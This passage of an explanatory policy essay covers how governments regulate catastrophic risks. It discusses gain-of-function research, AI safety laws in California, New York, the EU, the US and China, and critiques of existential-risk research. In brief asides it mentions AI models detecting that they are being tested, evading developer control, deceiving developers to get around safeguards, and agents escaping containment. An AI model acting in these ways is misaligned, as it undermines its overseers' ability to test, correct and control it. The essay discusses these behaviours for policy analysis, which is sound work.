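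Without regulation, companies would adopt new technologies too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt them in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which might be among the first to use it. In principle, a government could correct this by taxing each sector for the expected damage that its companies ignore, but it would need detailed knowledge of every sector to set the rates. A single tax on all sectors is simpler and would slow adoption, but it could not change the order in which sectors adopt.

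When officials cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they may do better to ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most damage until the risk has fallen far enough. For example, they might allow AI in translation but not in power station controls. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial. They prove that, under simplified conditions, some such ban is always better than no regulation. Officials still have to know which sectors are the most dangerous, but that is easier than calculating the right tax for each.

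### Preparing to act later

Regulation that changes with the evidence works only if governments have people who can gather that evidence and understand it. The *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, offers general guidance on building that ability. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence (such as horizon scanning), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation.

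A government applying the framework to geoengineering might first decide how to weigh safety against fairness between countries. It would watch for signs that a state or company was preparing to inject particles into the atmosphere, and consult people whose rainfall might change. It could permit small, supervised trials with a review after each, while negotiating technical standards with other governments. Only the trials and reviews resemble the cycle used for soot. Much of the rest starts earlier, when scientists are still deciding what to develop.

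*Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes how the OECD has since used the framework to build a toolkit for neurotechnology and, with the World Health Organization, a tool for assessing new health technologies. The framework is a good checklist of what governments tend to forget. It helps much less when its values conflict, and it does not specify how strong the evidence of danger must be before a government stops a project.

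In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make a narrower proposal, for AI only. They think AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be like. They also think governments will have to oversee it and will need years to learn how. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation now while building the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well later.

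Winter and Bullock's measures include requiring developers to report safety information, protecting whistleblowers, testing models and hiring experts. They expect these to cost developers very little. A reporting rule that the American government proposed and later abandoned would, they say, have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The government would pay most of the cost of the measures, and Winter and Bullock think it should be willing to spend almost without limit. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of a measure being useful would justify the money.

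That argument would support almost any AI programme, so officials cannot use it to choose between them. It also does not account for Martin and Pindyck's point that efforts to prevent different catastrophes compete for the same budget. A more modest version is convincing, because experts and secure reporting channels cost little compared with what is at stake, and a government cannot put them in place in a week.

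Winter and Bullock reject anticipatory governance because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for instance, the US Congress passed a law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The OECD also regards emerging technologies as unpredictable and wants better information, so its main disagreement with Winter and Bullock is over who should direct a technology's development. The OECD wants governments and the public to influence it from the start, whereas Winter and Bullock would mostly leave it to developers until governments know more.

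If Wansley is right about how industries become entrenched, the option to regulate later may become harder to use just as governments learn enough to use it well. Winter and Bullock also leave out a broad expansion of emergency powers because they fear that governments would abuse them. This fear is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the classic AI catastrophes would call for quick and decisive executive action. Without broader emergency powers, a government could have excellent information about a dangerous system but no clear authority to stop it. One reader of Bullock's shorter version of the proposal (2026) commented that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option.

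### When the first serious harm is the catastrophe

Learning from small harms gives no warning if the first serious harm is the catastrophe, and a long period without harm may make matters worse. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a company that is more willing to take risks than the public and learns about its technology faster than the regulator does. If the possible harms are rare and extreme, each year without a disaster makes the company a little more confident, until it is willing to continue when the public, given the same information, would not be. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that it can lead to worse results than learning nothing.

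They recommend a hard limit on how far the company may develop or deploy the technology. Below the limit the company pays no tax on going further, so it still has good reason to stop if it discovers a danger. The regulator raises or lowers the limit as its own information changes. A limit is a better safeguard than a tax, which an overconfident company might pay and carry on. But the regulator still needs a source of evidence other than a disaster, and the model assumes that the regulator wants what the public wants. The EPA's attempt to abandon its own soot standard shows how a change of leadership can reverse a regulator's aims.

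Some of that evidence can come from near misses. In the summer of 2026, several leading AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to an event announcement by LawAI (2026). How much regulators can learn from near misses depends on how often accidents become catastrophes. If one accident in 100 does, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the first ten will, leaving regulators ten chances to learn. If one in two does, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent. Near misses are therefore useful for laboratory infections with viruses that spread poorly, but much less useful for a virus designed to spread. Regulators also have to hear about near misses to learn from them, which is a good argument for mandatory reporting.

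Tests let people look for danger without waiting for an accident. An inspector can order harmless fragments of a dangerous virus's DNA to see whether a supplier's screening catches them. Evaluators can check whether an AI model gives expert help with weapons before its developer releases it. Tests are better at revealing danger than at proving safety, because evaluators may miss a way to bring out an ability, and AI systems can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A small geoengineering trial could show how the released particles behave, but not how the climate and farming would respond if a worldwide programme suddenly stopped.

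Of these methods, only scenarios can address a disaster that has no precedent and cannot be tested safely, because they do not require an accident or experiment. However, people can ignore an imagined disaster more easily than a real one. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, for example, the British government had not acted on the main lessons of its 2016 influenza exercise.

Triggers fixed in advance are meant to prevent that kind of inaction. Legislators decide now what will happen if a particular warning sign appears. For example, if tests show that an AI model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the law could bar its developer from releasing it until independent testers approve the safeguards. Because legislators have already made the decision, the industry has less chance to lobby against it when the evidence arrives. Leading AI developers have put similar commitments in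 their own safety frameworks.

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for a response. If a dangerous ability doubles every six months and safeguards take a year to put in place, the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If experts' estimates of that level differ by a factor of four, a regulator who uses the lowest may act a year too soon. That would often be acceptable to avoid a catastrophe, but it is a real drawback, and developers will object to it.

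Choosing what to measure is just as difficult. In 2024 California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore prefer to let an agency define which models a law covers, since it can update a definition faster than a legislature can. But an agency that can quickly broaden a law's coverage can usually narrow it quickly too. A legislature could let the agency broaden coverage alone but require a public review, open to challenge in court, before the agency narrows it.

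Triggers are only as reliable as the tests and reports they depend on. For research on viruses that might spread between people, it is sensible to start with a strict limit and relax it as evidence shows that safeguards work, because the first escape could be catastrophic. For geoengineering, even a well-chosen trigger could be dangerous. Halting aerosol injections as soon as rainfall failed might cause sudden warming, so the rule would have to reduce them gradually over many years.

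## How catastrophic risk has been written into law

US policy on engineered viruses has generally become stricter over time. The government paid for experiments that made pathogens more dangerous, tightened its rules after public alarms, and introduced its first explicit ban on funding in July 2026. For advanced AI, lawmakers have mostly required companies to publish their own precautions. The difference may have more to do with who funds each technology than with how dangerous it looks.

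### Pathogen research before 2025

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it has nothing to do with pandemics, but a small part could help cause one. The dispute over that part began in 2011 with experiments on H5N1 bird flu in ferrets. H5N1 had an estimated death rate of about 60 per cent in people but rarely spread between them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for the experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped work until early 2013 because of the controversy.

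In October 2014, after a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Officials did not know how large the risk was, so they stopped the work until they had a way to judge it. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying the projects it thought the pause covered. The precaution was mild because it applied only to federal money and three kinds of virus, and so did not affect most research, but it lasted more than three years.

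The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended the pause in December 2017, when it began reviewing risky proposals one at a time. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applied to research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen made more transmissible or more virulent that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. The agency considering the grant decided which proposals met the test and sent them to a panel of specialists in fields such as biosafety, law and ethics. The panel made a recommendation, and the agency made the final decision.

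The panel used eight criteria and had to recommend against any proposal that failed one of them. The potential benefits to society had to justify the risks, and no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The second requirement is a useful addition to cost-benefit analysis, because a large benefit could not justify a dangerous experiment if a safer one would provide it too. HHS exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development to protect routine public health work.

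The panel had reviewed only three proposals by January 2023, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so agencies could interpret the phrase differently. GAO concluded in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should.

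The dispute over a study of modified bat coronaviruses shows how such definitions determined which research was reviewed. Scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China carried out the study with NIH funding. Critics argued that the 2014 pause should have stopped it and that the 2017 framework should then have applied. NIH reportedly concluded that the study met the criteria of neither, so the review panel never weighed its risks and benefits. Others defended NIH's conclusion, arguing that the original virus could already infect human cells.

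In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader rules that would have covered pathogens likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease and experiments that weakened people's existing immunity. The most worrying research proposals would have needed review by the research institution, the funding agency and its parent department. The rules were still narrower than those proposed earlier, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's policy, gave the new one an A minus but complained that the public would learn too little about the research under review.

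Universities had prepared to follow the rules from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

### The 2026 ban on federal funding

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), called for suspending "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

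The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) forbids federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the research aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. Second, it could cause "significant negative societal consequences".

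The seven outcomes nearly match a list in the 2017 framework, which required reviewers to take extra care with such research. In the new policy, they are part of the test for refusing funding. The old list made an exception for weakening immunity with a clinical or agricultural justification, which the new list omits.

Agencies may still fund research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, but only after an independent review finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. Scientists first classify their own proposals. If a proposal might be dangerous, a committee at their institution helps them assess its risks and benefits. The funding agency then sends it to a single government review body, whose members include experts in microbiology, ethics and law enforcement. The body has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the agency decides. Each year the body may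 also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists classified as harmless, which could catch some that would have escaped review under the 2017 framework.

The government is less clear about how officials should weigh the benefits. It first says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but adds in a footnote that reviewers should weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. It does not explain how much benefit would be enough, or whether benefit could justify an experiment that otherwise meets the definition of dangerous.

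GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that high-risk research on pathogens has taught scientists how they infect people and spread, but that experts do not broadly agree on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. Evidence about the benefits will not settle whether to approve such research, because reviewers who demand a direct medical benefit could reject most of it, while those who count scientific knowledge could approve much of it.

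Harm far smaller than a global catastrophe can trigger the ban. The government's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in a farm product. The policy also covers all disease-causing microorganisms, while earlier frameworks relied on a limited list, according to Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. A list can miss a new pathogen, but it lets scientists check whether the rules apply to them.

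The policy's breadth has drawbacks. In 2025 officials suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The suspension continues until the review body is in place and agencies have issued detailed guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. Even failing to recognise an unexpected dangerous result can bring these penalties, so a cautious university may well give up valuable work that is close to what the policy restricts.

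The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects to the broad definitions and high penalties, and expects the ban to leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, thinks officials could make the policy anything from "too permissive to too restrictive". The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who had been fairly positive about the 2024 rules, believes the aim is to discourage research into infectious diseases. Lipsitch's and Gronvall's comments appear in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

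The policy comes close to the strong precautionary principle, because scientists must show that their work is not dangerous before they can get funding. It would fail Steel's consistency test if reviewers stopped work essential for a vaccine against a likely pandemic.

The government protects innovation by not prohibiting the development of essential medical products, allowing 30-day reviews in emergencies, and requiring officials to revisit the policy at least every four years. It also exempts most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new organisms. This exemption could become a serious gap if AI makes the design stage much easier. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor AI in biology but have not banned it from hazardous projects.

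Privately funded research is already a larger gap. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding has to report any privately funded work of this kind, but the government only encourages companies without such funding to adopt similar controls. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation. Officials could ban much of the work without an act of Congress by refusing to fund it, but they have no such power over AI companies, which raise most of their money privately.

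### What California requires of AI developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law to require standard safety disclosures from the developers of the most advanced AI models. The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

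- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Lawmakers excluded information that people can easily find elsewhere, and falls in share prices don't count as damage.

The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use and how they protect their models from theft. Before or when they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and of any outside involvement in it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they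 use internally, which matters because the most capable systems may never go on sale.

All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who work on safety for reporting serious dangers. But the state can fine only the large developers, up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 gives officials no power to block a model, and companies choose their own safeguards. However, a large company that publishes a framework and then ignores it breaks the law. In Casper and colleagues' terms, California has adopted process rules, which produce evidence without limiting what companies may build. The law is also partly adaptive, because from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of covered models and developers, though the legislature would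 still have to act.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gives the original harm threshold as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The amendment aligned the definition with California's. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

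New York still differs from California in some ways. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists additional requirements on incidents and on disclosing who owns the company. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator can also write rules. That should let New York respond to new evidence faster than California.

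The EU AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which it defines without specifying a number of deaths. This risk arises from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely, with significant effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

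The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. It singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Those that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

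| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | No figure |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
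| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection for innovation | Fewer duties below $500 million in revenue | Same | Exemption for models used only in research; simpler terms for small firms |

The EU's rules are more precautionary than the American laws because they require companies to reduce systemic risks as well as disclose them, though the company makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU, compared with up to $1 million for a violation in California. For such a company, bad publicity is probably a stronger reason than the fine to comply with the American laws.

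Federal action could still override both state laws. In late 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the order's main tools as lawsuits by the Department of Justice and cuts in broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general override. Under SB 53, if the federal government sets an equally strict standard for reporting incidents, California may let companies follow the federal standard instead.

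### Small thresholds for very large disasters

Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a catastrophe. On the British risk register, 51 deaths would be a "moderate" impact, the third of five levels. RAND's lower threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths, 200,000 times as many.

A threshold near the global level would be almost useless for law enforcement, though. No company would have had an incident to report, and a prosecutor could hardly prove that a model might kill 10 million people. A smaller disaster can also be a warning of a larger one, because a model that gives expert help with a weapon that kills 60 people might help somebody else with one that kills far more. California's three routes to harm include two of the main ways AI might cause a global catastrophe, so companies that look for risks of smaller disasters should often find risks of larger ones too.

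The low threshold is less useful for comparing dangers. A company can treat a risk of 60 deaths and a risk of human extinction as the same kind of problem, much as the capped British scale does. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring companies to report the worst plausible outcome as well as whether it passes the threshold.

The words "foreseeable and material" in SB 53 may also exclude some tail risks. The law doesn't define "material", so a company could dismiss a small chance of human extinction, as an official could under More's rules. The definition covers only harm from a single incident, so it would exclude a gradual loss of human control over government or the economy.

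A more immediate weakness of California's rules is that developers must report the theft of a model, or its escape from their control, as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Many near misses would therefore go unreported. The European code is better here because it covers theft and escape even if nobody is hurt.

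### The US federal position

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

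Export controls let officials act within days without waiting for Congress, which could help in an emergency. But companies cannot easily plan for the use of this power if they don't know what would trigger it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework. The policy is formally voluntary, and its 30-day limit protects companies from long delays. But when officials force a company to withdraw a model, they are acting as a precaution, and outsiders cannot tell how much evidence they require.

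The White House has since added voluntary commitments, the Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the standards require. The accord could produce better evidence than a company's description of its own safeguards, but because the commitments are voluntary, the government has little to enforce if a company breaks them.

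The proposals for binding law differ most in who would have to prove what. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems that show listed warning signs. It would also pause advanced development. The bill is a strong precautionary measure because it treats the possible harm as a sufficient reason to stop. Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would also outlaw existing systems.

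A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress takes nearly the opposite approach. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This standard resembles Thierer's test and shares its troublesome requirement that the threat be immediate. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

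Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later outlined a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under it, the government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That delay is a compromise between precaution and innovation, giving testers some time without stopping development. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

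### China's approach

China requires more before release than any of the American laws. Under interim measures from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The measures mainly control content. They protect innovation by exempting research and products that companies do not offer to the public, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without being covered.

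Chinese officials address catastrophic risk more directly in guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, but it is not binding and has no casualty threshold like California's. China therefore requires prior approval for public services and relies on guidance for the most extreme dangers.

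### What experts thought would work

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts whether each of 11 kinds of legal and policy measures was desirable and feasible as a way to make developers reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. The RAND study used the Delphi method, with three rounds of questions in January and February 2025.

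The experts were not very hopeful about most of the measures. They saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards, and the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. As the study went on, they became more doubtful that most measures were feasible. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

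The results are poor evidence about which measures would prevent the most harm. A strict rule could rank low because experts expected Congress to reject it, even if it would work well once adopted. The panel was also small, and it answered before California, New York or the federal government took any of the steps described here.

In line with some of its expectations, states acted before Congress did, and much of the federal policy is voluntary. But the federal government imposed severe export controls without a comprehensive law, and six companies have now promised to hire outside auditors. Experts might therefore rate some of the stricter measures as more feasible today.

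Romanosky and colleagues suggest starting with steps that do not need the federal government, along with legal safe harbours, which would protect outside researchers from being sued for testing a company's model in good faith. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but it has no safe harbour for independent researchers. Adding one would place little burden on companies and give regulators a source of evidence that the companies do not control.

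## Who decides, and whose values count

Romanosky and colleagues consulted 24 American experts on AI policy, but not the billions of other people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe or who might wait longer for new medicines under strict rules. Critics object that a small group is choosing which disasters matter most and how much progress or freedom to give up to prevent them.

### A small field with unusual values

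Two of these critics worked at two of the field's main research centres, in Oxford and Cambridge, when they wrote the first version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). In the later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the field's leading approach "techno-utopian" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists value the chance for people to become more than human, for instance by living far longer or becoming much more intelligent. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, so they count additional happy people as a gain. Strong longtermists think that in some decisions the effects on the distant future matter most. Cremer and Kemp accept that not every author in the field holds all three.

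These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom counts a failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would then be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. This makes it hard to recommend stopping a dangerous technology, because stopping for good would be a catastrophe too. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord's *The Precipice* names AI as the largest existential risk of the next century but recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying its development.

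They think few people share this outlook. In a survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, a broad group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Much of the field's money comes from a few very rich donors. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, which two billionaires founded, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, though not all of it went to existential risk.

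These figures are weak evidence of what researchers in the field believe, since neither survey asked them. An unusual belief can also be true, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge. They argue more convincingly that nobody knows which moral theory is right, so letting one theory shape policies that affect everyone is risky.

Some philosophers reject the longtermist premise. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. The disagreement matters when the same money could help either present or future people. Cremer and Kemp say longtermists have no principled rule for when the living should come first.

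The usual response is that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on these questions. Killing the 8 billion people now alive would be terrible by almost any moral standard, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending a lot to avoid it. Cremer and Kemp largely agree, writing that there is a "strong case" for concern about extinction under different theories of value.

This response is a good defence of working on the problem, but it does not justify all of the field's priorities. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, except that shelters could save 1 per cent of people, or 80 million. If we count only people alive today, the shelters save 80,000 expected lives. A vaccine programme that prevented a pandemic with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 500 million people would save 5 million expected lives, about 60 times as many. Someone who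 also counts all the generations that could descend from the survivors might still choose the shelters. A government that wants broad public support should therefore be able to defend its choice without counting those generations, or say openly that it is counting them.

### Drastic measures in the name of survival

Cremer and Kemp also fear what governments might do if they took extinction seriously. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which leaders respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and escaping normal oversight. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. The danger of a sudden nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. If the threat is the end of humanity, almost any measure can look proportionate. Bostrom has proposed universal surveillance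 and argued that countries may sometimes need to violate another's sovereignty to stop a technology that could cause extinction.

Emergency powers may not save lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. Badly prepared governments may both lose more people and rely more on emergency powers, so the study does not show that the powers caused the deaths.

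Some emergencies require speed, and a health minister may have to quarantine a city before parliament can meet. But a quarantine that lapses unless parliament renews it each month is much less dangerous than permanent surveillance of everyone, so the argument for the quarantine does not justify the surveillance.

Cremer and Kemp's preferred policies would also require some enforcement. They want governments to consider bans and moratoriums more seriously, and cite a 1970s treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. They think the treaty curtailed further research. A ban on something more people wanted, such as advanced AI, would need inspectors and penalties, which would require some of the state power they distrust.

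They suggest several remedies:

- Researchers should study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be and what kind of society is best.
- They should state their moral and factual assumptions openly.
- They should borrow methods from climate science and disaster planning, which count the harm that a response might do as well as the original danger.
- The field should recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and put its policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

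The first two would take little effort and would make disagreements easier to follow. For example, journalists often report Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, and a separate estimate for extinction would make that mistake less likely. The case for assemblies rests partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a more uniform group whose members are individually better at solving problems. However, their model assumes that people can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it, which is a strong assumption for disasters that have never happened.

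### Which way to innovate

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, raised a different objection in the same 2014 British government volume as Beckstead and Ord. In *Towards Innovation Democracy?*, the fully referenced version of his chapter, Stirling (2014) complains that officials usually ask only whether a technology's risks are "tolerable", and often when it is too late to change much, after companies and governments have chosen which technologies to develop. He wants people to ask "which way?", "what alternatives?" and "who says?" as well as "how fast?"

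Stirling uses food as an example. People argue about whether genetically modified crops are safe, as if the only choice were to accept or reject them. But breeders produced a flood-tolerant rice by crossing existing plants with the help of genetic markers, without inserting foreign genes. Better storage and land reform might help poor farmers even more. Stirling thinks genetic modification gets so much attention partly because companies can patent the results and earn royalties.

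An early choice can be hard to reverse. Companies promoted lead as a petrol additive over alcohol-based products, which were less profitable but already known to be less harmful. In the 1970s, opponents of nuclear power helped push Denmark towards alternatives. Stirling suggests that without these opponents the modern wind industry might never have become competitive.

He argues that no scientific method can settle such choices, because the options rank differently under equally reasonable assumptions. He therefore wants the public to debate them openly. He also has a partial answer to Collingridge's dilemma. Nobody can reliably predict a young technology's effects, but people can ask from the start who wants it and why.

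This is a valuable addition to risk assessment, and it overlaps with differential development, since both look for safer ways to get the same benefits. But it cannot replace assessing how risky a technology is. The Australian researchers who accidentally made mousepox much deadlier were looking for a way to control mice, and people debating their motives would probably have approved the work. Choosing a safer direction also gives a country limited protection if another country chooses a dangerous one.

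### How the public could take part

British researchers tried public deliberation about geoengineering on a small scale in the early 2010s. The SPICE project planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose held up by a balloon, to test equipment that might one day spray particles into the stratosphere. The psychologist Nick Pidgeon and his colleagues held workshops on the plan with about 30 members of the public in three cities. Almost all of the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using particles to cool the climate.

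The participants distinguished a harmless experiment from the technology it might lead to, which they could not have done in a simple vote for or against geoengineering. It is less clear whether their views made any difference. The project's leaders cancelled the test in 2012, citing a dispute over a patent application and the lack of rules for such experiments.

Citizens' assemblies are larger and more formal. In 2019 and 2020, one in France brought together 150 people, chosen by lot, to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They met over about nine months and made 149 proposals, including a new crime of "ecocide" for severe environmental damage. Parliament later adopted a weaker version of that offence. Cremer and Kemp cite climate assemblies as evidence that ordinary people often become more concerned and more willing to act when they study a danger closely.

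An assembly on a low-probability catastrophe would have a harder task, because its members could not look at the damage so far. They would be no better able than experts to judge whether the chance of an engineered pandemic was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. Organisers could instead show them the full range of expert estimates, with the reasons for it, and ask which precautions they would accept at each end. The organisers would have to express each probability in several ways, because people's answers can depend heavily on the wording. For dangerous biology, they would also have to leave out details that could help an attacker, so members would depend more than usual on the experts' summaries.

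Representation is also difficult when a risk is global. The Global Assembly, held around the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, chose 100 people worldwide by lottery. Each represented about 80 million people, so a country the size of the United Kingdom could expect at most one member. The assembly could not make any government follow its recommendations.

Deliberation can also make policy more cautious than it should be. Cremer and Kemp note that many experts consider the public far too worried about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Japan's nuclear shutdown shows that such caution can kill people. This is another reason to tell an assembly about the downsides of each precaution as well as the danger. An assembly is best suited to questions that can wait most of a year, such as whether to fund geoengineering research or what conditions to place on risky virus experiments.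 It could not decide in time whether to withdraw an AI model that had just escaped its developer's control.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

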